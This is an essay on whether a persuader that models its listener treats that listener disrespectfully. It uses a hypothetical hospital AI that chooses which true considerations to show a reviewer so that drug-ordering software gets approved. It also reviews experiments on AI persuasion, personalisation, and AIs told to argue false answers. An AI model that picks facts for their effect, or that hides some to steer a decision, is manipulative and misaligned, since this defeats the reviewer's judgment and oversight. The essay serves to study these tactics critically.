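The hospital reviewer could make this complaint. The system planned what the reviewer would read and conclude, and nothing the reviewer thought could change its goal of getting the drug-ordering software approved. But either of these can be true without the other. An engineer who correctly expects an inspector to pass a bridge may still be ready to repair it if the inspector finds a crack. A salesperson may misjudge a customer all afternoon and never consider whether the customer needs the product. The salesperson seems to show less respect than the engineer,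 despite understanding the other person less. If so, Buss's complaint is mainly about plans that the other person can't influence, and a persuader can have such a plan without a good model of the listener.

### Engaging with people and managing them

Peter Strawson drew a related contrast in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. We ordinarily engage with other adults as people who can offend us, earn our gratitude and argue with us. We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. He thought that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can talk and even negotiate with them, but we can only pretend to reason with them.

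By that standard, the system only pretended to reason with the reviewer, although the reviewer's own reasoning was real. But Strawson didn't think the two attitudes completely exclude each other. A doctor who knows that shocked patients forget numbers may give bad news and leave the survival statistics for the next visit, but still answer every question honestly. The doctor is both managing the patient a little and reasoning with them.

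Marshall applies a similar contrast to a method of political canvassing that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested. Canvassers ask voters to remember a time when people judged them for being different, then to consider how that relates to the experiences of transgender people, for example. They listen without criticising. Conversations of about ten minutes shift opinions by several percentage points for several months. Marshall thinks the method is manipulative unless something defeats the charge, because the canvassers seem open-minded when they aren't, and because they treat voters as psychological subjects instead of fellow reasoners. The canvassers never mention their training in how stories lower people's defences.

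The canvassers' advantage is a technique that the voter doesn't know about. They may know nothing about the particular voter at the door, so a better understanding of the listener can't be what makes them manipulative. Marshall adds that the disrespect could disappear completely if two people had similar training and freely agreed to use any technique they liked on each other.

Henry Johnstone, an American philosopher of argument, made this kind of equality a requirement. In what he called bilateral argument, arguers use only devices that the other party could also use. If "could" means "is able to", the rule excludes most teaching, because pupils can't choose examples to expose their teacher's misunderstandings. If it means only that the arguer would allow it, the hospital system passes too easily, because it could let the reviewer study it for a year without any risk that the reviewer's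 arguments would change its goal. It seems fairer to ask whether the other party has a real chance of changing the arguer's mind. The system would fail that test, but so would a lobbyist with a fixed position who had only just heard of the reviewer.

### Using someone as a mere means

Jongepier and Wieland look to the persuader's attitude to explain what is wrong. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), they discuss political microtargeting, the use of personal data to send individuals tailored political messages. A colleague told them that personalised advertisements were annoying more because of the companies' "indifferent attitude towards me" than because of the shoes they might sell.

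To explain this, they use Pauline Kleingeld's interpretation of Kant, on which you use people as a mere means if you don't make your use of them conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent. It isn't enough that they happen to consent. In one example, a company called Oxbridge Analytica profiles voters' moral principles to get a fascist elected. Frank, a voter, thinks it over and consents, but the company would have profiled him anyway, so it still uses him as a mere means.

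On this account, microtargeting can be wrong even if it never changes a vote. Jongepier and Wieland do describe some evidence that it works, from two Dutch experiments by Brahim Zarouali and colleagues. Software classified participants as extraverts or introverts from their writing, and the researchers showed them political advertisements that did or didn't match their personality. In one experiment, introverts responded more to a warning that the country's safety was at stake, and extraverts to a claim that the country was safer than ever. A party that sent both messages would mislead at least one group, whatever its attitude to consent.

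Jongepier and Wieland object less to a party that sends everyone true and consistent arguments. They think a party could in principle microtarget people respectfully if it wanted their votes to reflect considered political choices, although they doubt that this will happen and think a ban may be justified. So a persuader who has a detailed model of a listener doesn't automatically treat that listener as a mere means.

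Whether the hospital system was respectful depends on whether it would have accepted a refusal. Its readiness to switch arguments proves little, since every persuader tries to answer likely objections. But a respectful persuader will accept some refusals, such as one from a reviewer who has heard the case and thought about it properly. A system whose only goal was approval would keep trying to overcome that refusal.

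### Good reasons from the wrong person

Persuaders can also be disrespectful when they have the listener's interests at heart. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. An example is a father who bombards his daughter with arguments for law school. Others accept that such persuasion can be wrong but explain it differently. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, says that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of their own knowledge or understanding.

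The hospital system is hard to fit into Tsai's account. It doesn't intrude, because hearing arguments about software is the reviewer's job. It may well act on a low opinion of the reviewer's judgment, for example by avoiding forecasts because the reviewer distrusts them, but it doesn't convey that opinion. A persuader that hides its model of the listener well is less insulting than the father in the sense that the listener never notices the insult. But hidden condescension also seems disrespectful. If it is, Tsai's second condition has to cover what an act expresses, whether or not anyone notices.

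Mitchell and Douglas extend Tsai's point with the idea of standing. An officer lacks the standing to blame a soldier for carrying out the officer's own immoral orders, and Mitchell and Douglas think people can lack the standing to persuade in the same way. In their example, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, has good reasons for one of the options and is sure Bertha would find them convincing. If Alice offers them unasked, she may wrong Bertha by arguing before Bertha has had time to think, or simply because it isn't her place. Mitchell and Douglas think it would be even more disrespectful to argue after Bertha had made a firm decision, because Alice would be implying that Bertha had decided wrongly.

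Alice's case doesn't support the view that understanding someone better makes it disrespectful to persuade them, because a close friend would understand Bertha much better and be more entitled to speak.

Marshall argues that political persuasion is generally disrespectful to some degree, even between equals, unless special circumstances remove the problem. The argument relies on two psychological assumptions, which Marshall admits are uncertain. People keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a community, and they also regard those beliefs as evidence of their own good judgment. A persuader then has three options:

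- **Ignore the personal reasons.** This is insensitive, because losing the belief could cost the listener friends or self-respect.
- **Mention them openly.** This is uncivil. Few people would like to hear that they worry about climate change mainly to stay connected to their intellectual community.
- **Take them into account without saying so.** This is often kinder and more effective, but Marshall thinks it treats the reasons like a puppet's strings.

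If Marshall is right, a persuader with a good model of the listener can neither ignore nor use what it knows without being disrespectful. But using that knowledge may not be as bad as it sounds. Suppose someone tells a churchgoer who is afraid of losing their community, "Plenty of people in your church accept this, and here is what they say about it." This takes the fear into account without accusing the listener of anything, and the listener can see exactly what the speaker has said. It is misleading only if the speaker is wrong about the church or pretends to have an open mind.

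Marshall, who calls himself "pro-persuasion", also thinks that persuasion can express respect and that some disrespectful persuasion is justified. In *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), a dissertation Marshall supervised, Galley goes further and treats persuading people as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Refusing to argue with someone because it might upset them can be condescending too.

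### Parents, teachers, therapists and old friends

In much ordinary persuasion, one person understands the other much better than the reverse. A mother who wants her six-year-old to wear a cycling helmet knows that statistics won't work but that the story of his cousin's accident will. A maths teacher can tell from one wrong answer what a pupil has misunderstood, and picks an example that will show the mistake. After a few months, a therapist may know which observation a patient is ready to hear. All three choose which true things to say by predicting how the listener will respond, and hardly anyone would call them disrespectful.

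These relationships have several features that the hospital case lacks:

| Persuader and listener | Do they share an aim? | Has the listener consented? | Does the persuader answer to anyone? | Should the gap shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and small child | Usually | No | To some extent | Yes |
| Teacher and pupil | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Therapist and patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
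| Old friends | Usually | Informally | To each other | Not necessarily |
| Hospital system and reviewer | Only by luck | No | Only if someone checks its selection | No |

A relationship can be respectful without consent, as with parents and small children, or without professional oversight, as with old friends. The shared aim seems to matter most. Suppose a therapist uses the understanding gained in treating a patient, and only true statements, to persuade the patient to invest in a restaurant that the therapist's brother owns. The therapist understands the patient no better than before, but almost everyone would now object. The patient's consent doesn't justify this, because it covered only treatment.

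If the therapist instead used these skills at a dinner party to talk a stranger out of smoking, the aim would be good, but the stranger wouldn't have consented and might reasonably be annoyed, though with less cause than the patient. Accountability also matters because patients can't see what their therapist is aiming at, so they rely on somebody being able to detect and punish abuse.

Strawson used parents and psychoanalysts to show that the objective attitude can be temporary. Parents manage small children partly so that they will grow up not to need it, and a psychoanalyst treats a patient's behaviour as a symptom to help the patient take part in ordinary relationships again. This excuse would not cover a private tutor who kept pupils confused so that they would go on paying, even if every lesson were accurate. It doesn't cover the hospital system either, because the system isn't meant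 to close the gap in understanding. The reviewer will understand the system no better after ten proposals than after one, while the system will have ten more decisions to learn from.

Friends are different because they usually understand each other. Marshall thinks that trusting friends can tell each other that their beliefs are self-serving without being uncivil, since each has helped the other out of mistakes before. Marshall adds that this may tempt a persuader to fake such a friendship. Greenspan, writing about manipulation more generally, says that autonomy is less central in small personal relationships, though it still limits what people may do to each other. A wife who knows that her husband hates making decisions when hungry may wait until after dinner to bring up their holiday, but a car dealer who had found this out would seem creepy for using it.

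### The gradual argument

Someone who wanted to defend the hospital system could start from the ordinary cases and work upwards:

1. A persuader who gives true and relevant reasons, knowing nothing special about the listener, doesn't manipulate the listener.
2. Learning one more fact about the listener never turns persuasion into manipulation.
3. So a persuader who knows everything about the listener doesn't manipulate the listener either.

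This argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so there seem to be no heaps. The argument also works in reverse. If the system manipulates the reviewer, and forgetting one fact about the reviewer never turns manipulation into honest persuasion, then a system that knew nothing about the reviewer would be manipulating too. The two versions can't both be right, so neither settles the question by itself.

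One reply is that there is a threshold, even if nobody can say exactly where it is. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that manipulation may be a vague concept, with clear cases and borderline ones. They adapt a comparison by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that geologists can study mountains without knowing exactly how small a mountain can be. On this view, premise 2 is false at some step, and clear cases of manipulation remain clear despite the vague border.

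It may be more natural to think that the wrong grows by degrees than to look for a border. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system that knows nothing about the reviewer can get bad software approved 10 per cent of the time, and each fact it learns adds a tenth of a percentage point. No single fact seems to matter, but after 800 facts the figure is 90 per cent. If the wrong lies in this power over the verdict, then each fact makes things slightly worse, and no single fact turns persuasion into manipulation.

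But the figure rises only because the system uses each fact to win. If the maths teacher had the same 800 facts, the pupils would be more likely to end up with the right answer. So Premise 2 is plausible if only the persuader's knowledge changes, while their aim and their way of choosing arguments stay good. The argument then shows that a vast listener model needn't make a teacher manipulative. It doesn't defend the hospital system, because a system that picks arguments only for their effect may already have been doing something wrong when it knew very little.

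This suggests that unequal understanding increases the risk of wronging someone but is not wrong in itself. Jongepier and Klenk call personalisation an "aggravating factor", meaning that it can make manipulation more effective, worse, or harder to avoid or contest. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, explain part of the risk: most people share certain biases, but each person also has particular fears, hopes and money troubles, and anyone who knows these can use them to steer that person. A lender that knew who was financially desperate could advertise expensive loans to exactly those people.

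English law treats some trusted advisers as a risk of this kind. If a client gives their solicitor a gift too large for ordinary motives to explain, the court presumes that the solicitor used undue influence. The law allows solicitors to understand their clients, but in such a case it makes the solicitor, who has the advantage, prove that they didn't abuse it.

### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers in the republican tradition of political thought think that power can be objectionable even when nobody abuses it. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave is still unfree because the master could give one at any time. On Philip Pettit's account, you dominate someone if you have the power to interfere in their choices and they don't control that power. Capasso applies this account to digital manipulation.

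Pettit doesn't count all interference as domination. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell them not to return it until 24 hours after you ask. If you ask for it tonight because you want a drink, your friend refuses. The friend is interfering with you, but on your terms. Similarly, a patient might ask a therapist to use everything the therapist knows to argue them out of drinking. The persuasion would be unequal, but the patient would have consented to it and could withdraw that consent.

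A persuader who gives only true reasons can still mislead by omission or, as Capasso points out, by giving too much information. A system that understands the reviewer well enough always has this power. Even if it gives the reviewer a complete and fair list, the reviewer depends on its choosing to do so again next time. This is how such a persuader could dominate someone, even though honest advice doesn't seem to be interference.

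Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe a possible real example. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them, but it didn't deny that it could. If Facebook was telling the truth, the teenagers had no complaint about manipulation, but they could still object to domination, because only the company's own policy protected them.

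*Digital Domination* (2025) claims more broadly that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, and concludes that users need ways to hold the more powerful party to account. For the reviewer, this could mean being able to read, correct and delete the listener model, and to consult another adviser.

One objection is that this makes domination far too common. An old friend could probably manipulate you, and it would be odd to say that someone with many close friends is less free than a hermit. Republicans can reply that friends are vulnerable to each other, and that a friend who abused your trust would lose you and perhaps others too. This reply is reasonable for most friendships, but it implies that a lonely person with one very perceptive friend has something to worry about, which may be true.

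Overseeing the system could also give the overseer power over the reviewer. Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* answers a similar objection from Thomas Simpson, who argues that republican freedom defeats itself because a people strong enough to control the state would also be strong enough to dominate each citizen. In the hospital, an auditor checking how the system used its model of the reviewer would need to see the model, and could then use it to influence the reviewer. Letting reviewers inspect their own models avoids giving this power to another person, but it only helps if they can understand what they find.

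Domination is also a somewhat different complaint from inequality. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) compares domination with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea of subordination, having someone set above you. A reviewer with full control over the system's listener model would no longer be dominated by it, but might still dislike working beside something that could read them so easily. That feeling is understandable, but it doesn't show that the system has treated the reviewer disrespectfully, just as a beginner's discomfort doesn't show that a chess teacher has been disrespectful.

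If the system hasn't misused its power, the reviewer's complaint about domination is about the arrangement, not any of the system's arguments. The complaint should go to the people who gave the system a detailed model of the reviewer without giving the reviewer a say over how the system used it.

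## Do AI systems persuade by modelling the listener?

The system in the hospital example gets the new software approved because it can predict how one reviewer will react to each argument. AI systems in experiments have also become very persuasive, but mostly by supplying a lot of information quickly. Personal data about the listener has usually added little to their persuasiveness.

### How AI overtook expert humans

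Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two (0.02 standard deviations). But their literature search ended in May 2025, some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and results varied widely between studies.

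In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

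| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The 4.6-point gap in the table pools several experiments. In the debaters' original experiment alone, the AI led by 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap by more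 than the table shows. But the debaters themselves improved by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Under those limits, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

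This suggests that the AI won by saying more, not by understanding the other person better. The slowed AI could still read everything the participant wrote. If it had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, that should have helped most when each message had room for only a point or two, because choosing the right point matters more then. Instead it tied with the debaters, even though its conversations ran for more turns.

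At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This held among the humans as well as among the AI conditions. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The humans reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

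Giving many claims may, however, partly substitute for modelling the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little, people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about. If the last explanation is right, a system that gave the hospital reviewer 37 facts, including the supplier's outage record, would not need to know about the reviewer's bad night during an outage. The reviewer would notice the outage record unprompted.

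### What happens when the AI gets personal data?

The most direct test of whether personal data makes AI more persuasive is an earlier and larger study by many of the same researchers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the models, the instructions, the training and what the AI knew about the person.

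| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

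The researchers tried three ways of personalising the AI. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it into the AI's instructions. They trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age and political party. They also used those details to help choose among possible replies. None of these methods gained more than 1 point. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that work through the listener's own values and experience, also did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing is the method that Marshall criticises.

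The fourth row of the table is the effect rule from the earlier discussion of how a persuader chooses arguments. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for the leading companies' models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. So an AI can become more persuasive by choosing replies for their predicted effect, even without a personal profile of the listener.

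But the 0.43 points understate how much it helps to understand a listener. The AI without personal data still read the participant's messages, and many people explain their views when they argue. The figure therefore measures what a profile adds to a conversation, not how the AI would do if it ignored what the person said.

Here too, information mattered most. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions. But the changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. About 30 per cent of its claims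 would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

### Why did other studies find larger gains?

Two well-known earlier studies seem to contradict this result. Salvi and colleagues ran short online debates in which GPT-4, when given people's demographic details, changed their opinions more often than human debaters did. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personalities or politics. Readers found the matched messages more persuasive, and the messages had more influence on how much they would pay or donate.

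These studies asked different questions. The result from Salvi and colleagues compares a well-informed AI with humans, whereas the 0.43 points compare an AI that has personal data with one that does not. Matz and colleagues used written messages instead of conversations, so the persuader knew only what was in the profile and could not learn from replies. Some of their results are ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which can rise without anyone changing their mind. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

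The kind of data also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to people's demographics should not help if people give those traits no weight. A system trying to sell software to the hospital reviewer can learn far more from the reviewer's one bad night during an outage than from the reviewer's age. Mistakes in tailoring can also weaken an appeal. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

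A newer experiment found a larger effect in a setting closer to the hospital's. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Real market data supported several rankings, and the researchers chose in advance which one the AI would argue for. In some conversations, the AI tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, but kept the same evidence and recommendation. This raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35 to 59 per cent. Matching the AI's manner to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

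Participants noticed that the AI was personalising its arguments and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy. Most of them probably had no firm opinion about three anonymous stocks, which would make them easier to persuade than people discussing politics. Their values also bore directly on the choice, since a cautious investor has reason to prefer a different stock from a bold one, but the AI's ranking did not depend on those values. The AI used them only to explain why its ranking would suit the investor, and it would have done the same for a different ranking.

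Other kinds of data may be more useful for persuasion than a profile. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants only halfway through that the chatbot could use these measurements. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of conversations when it received the measurements and 26 per cent when it did not. The study was very small, and the chatbot that received the data also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. It also asked fewer questions, which makes it hard to tell whether the measurements themselves made the difference.

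### A game in which saying everything loses

An AI in a political conversation can keep adding facts, so it has little need to work out which ones matter to the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames in which adding more facts fails.

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target is missing four of them and initially prefers C, but would choose B if fully informed. The target will choose A only after learning two particular facts and not learning certain others.

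In a game about AI policy, for example, the persuader can win by revealing that option A would speed up development and that option C would make language models less safe. If the persuader also reveals that option B would increase both development speed and public trust, the listener chooses B instead. As in the hospital, the persuader can use true and relevant facts to lead the listener to an option that a fully informed listener would reject.

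It is hard to win by luck. The persuader must reveal two of the nine facts and keep two others hidden, while the other five make no difference. Someone who draws six facts at random, with repeats allowed, avoids both harmful facts with probability (7/9)⁶, or about 22 per cent. If they avoid those, they have about a 34 per cent chance of drawing both useful facts, so the overall success rate is 7.5 per cent. Drawing more or fewer than six facts lowers it.

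Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, on three kinds of target. The first was a rational bot that answered questions honestly but volunteered no information, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values. The second was people playing a role with assigned values, and the third was people acting on values they had reported in a survey. In the "revealed" version of the experiment, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, which amounts to being given a model of the listener. In the "hidden" version, the persuader had to ask or guess.

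| Target | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Given a model of the listener, o3 was much better than people at picking the right two facts for the bot, but it did no better than chance when it had to build the model itself. It asked the bot fewer questions than the human persuaders did and disclosed about twice as many facts, which is a poor strategy in this game. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports the first version of the experiment, which had a similar result with the older model o1-preview. That model won 78 per cent of games when the listener model was revealed but did not clearly beat chance when it was hidden.

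Against real people, o3 did well even in the hidden version, while asking them very little. In the role-playing games it asked an average of 0.4 questions about what the target knew or valued. The researchers calculated that o3 would have won only 2 per cent of those games, instead of 51, if the rational bot had read the same messages and made the choice. People must have been responding to something besides the selected facts. They may have gone along with the persuader when they saw no disadvantage in it, and those with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

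This did not usually leave the role-playing targets worse off. By their assigned values, they almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose better, partly because some games had an option that suited both sides.

The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the person's first choice did not match the values they had reported. With looser exclusions, the difference between o3's revealed and hidden results is no longer statistically significant. The results with bots are more reliable, but it's unclear why o3 failed in the hidden version. It may have understood other minds poorly, planned badly, or expected a more cooperative partner. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so its failure to ask the right questions is weak evidence about what current systems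 can do.

MindGames and the political experiments together suggest that a listener model is most useful when saying everything would backfire. The hospital system is in that situation because it can present only five considerations, and half of all the considerations it has count against the software.

### Can an AI rehearse on a simulated listener?

An AI that is poor at questioning people could still try out thousands of arguments on a good simulation of them and send only the best, much as the hospital system compares its 252 possible sets. Moore and colleagues' study, which asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, also tested how well software can imitate such listeners.

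The simplest way to model a listener is to ask a language model to play one, but this works badly. These simulated listeners changed their beliefs more when a persuader kept repeating that a proposition was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the point. In one conversation about internet censorship, the simulated listener's belief barely changed after GPT-5's arguments but went from about 3 to 92 out of 100 after repetition alone.

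The researchers built a better simulated listener from a network of connected beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span supports the belief that social media are making people stupid. The software splits each message into separate claims and works out which beliefs each claim affects. It then adjusts the probability of those beliefs based on the claim's relevance and on whether this listener responds to logic, emotion or authority. A language model then writes the listener's reply.

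This listener was less moved by repetition than by argument. A language model acting as judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the simple simulation's. But in a comparison with 76 real people, its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simple simulation's was 0.145. It was therefore hardly any better at predicting a particular person, which the hospital system would need to do.

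A persuader trained on a poor simulation could also learn the wrong tactics. Moore and colleagues tested five newer models on the simulated listeners, along with a sixth persuader that used only repetition. Repetition ranked first or second against the simple simulations, but last against the network of beliefs.

*A Thousand Faces* (2026) makes simulated listeners more individual by giving them detailed personal backgrounds to draw on when they judge an argument. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI can infer such details during the conversation. In one case, a simulated client mentions being a lab technician, and the AI succeeds by helping the client separate metaphor from reality. General arguments often did worse, even when well written. These results show that AI can pick up and use clues about a listener, but not yet how much those clues help it persuade real people.

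### Do these effects appear outside experiments?

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, long conversations full of facts persuaded people best, but the participants were paid. Few people may choose to argue with a chatbot at length about a subject like housing policy without being paid. The AI in the 2026 study competed against strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than those strangers were.

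The fourth experiment in the 2026 study provides evidence on the other side. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The experiment measured real donations, though people may be more generous with a bonus they have just received than with their own savings.

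The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A political campaign might therefore need to reach the same people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

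None of this would protect the hospital reviewer much, because reading the proposal is part of the job and the system has to convince the reviewer only on the day of the decision. People who ask for advice are in a similar position. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five Americans who followed financial advice from AI acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question.

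### What this means for the puzzle

Understanding the individual listener has so far played a smaller part in AI persuasion than the philosophical worry assumes. The more important epistemic asymmetry in these experiments concerns the subject, since the AI can produce more facts about housing or taxation than the listener can, and faster. A listener could object that nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. This complaint differs from the hospital reviewer's because it applies even if the AI picked none of the claims with that listener in mind.

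This could change as AI systems learn more about the people who use them. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice every day. The AI either remembered their earlier conversations, had a profile of them from a survey, or had neither. Repeated contact affected how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it more than personalisation did. But personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice. If people tell a system more because it remembers them, its model of them will improve without a survey.

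Researchers could test how much a model of the listener adds in a case like the hospital's by giving an AI a fixed list of true considerations, letting it present only five, and varying what it knows about the person deciding. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they changed how the AI framed the evidence rather than which evidence people saw.

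## Does truth keep an advantage against a much stronger persuader?

The hospital reviewer's approval is evidence of the drug-ordering software's quality only if the system would have found it harder to win approval for worse software. Aristotle would have expected it to be harder, because he believed that true things are almost always easier to prove and to believe. If he was right, the reviewer's judgment still helps distinguish good software from bad, even though the system chose every argument. But if a strong persuader succeeds just as often when it is wrong, the reviewer's conviction depends only on which conclusion the system argued for.

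A likelihood ratio can measure truth's advantage. If a persuader wins people over 80 per cent of the time when its conclusion is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false, being persuaded is evidence for the conclusion, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time either way, being persuaded is no evidence at all, however good the arguments seemed.

In several experiments, an AI has argued for true answers with some people and false answers with others. Most of these experiments let the AI lie, so they are an imperfect guide to the reviewer's case. Lying should mostly help the false side, because the AI can invent evidence when the real evidence runs out. But listeners who check the evidence can catch a lie, a risk the AI wouldn't face if it used only true facts.

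### Listeners who are unsure

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with over 1,000 people. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Most then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to defend and that it could state falsehoods.

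The fairest comparison uses 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right. The AI persuaded participants 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 71 per cent when it was wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, so a listener who started at even odds and was persuaded should be only 53 per cent confident that the AI is right.

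Almost all of this gap came from people who were already sure of their answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with participants who were 50 per cent confident, and 17 points with those who were 90 per cent confident. People who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of, where truth had hardly any advantage.

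Participants who noticed falsehoods rarely held them against the adviser. In an experiment where nobody told them the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong in four conversations won the fifth 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an AI that had been right in all four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 per cent. A hospital reviewer seldom gets such feedback, because nobody finds out how the rejected software would have performed.

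One experiment also used human advisers, ordinary participants with no special training. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time. For a listener who starts at even odds that an answer is true, being persuaded by one of these amateurs therefore justifies 66 per cent confidence in it, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was wider for the human advisers. That could be chance, but it is what one would expect if stronger persuaders depend less on being right.

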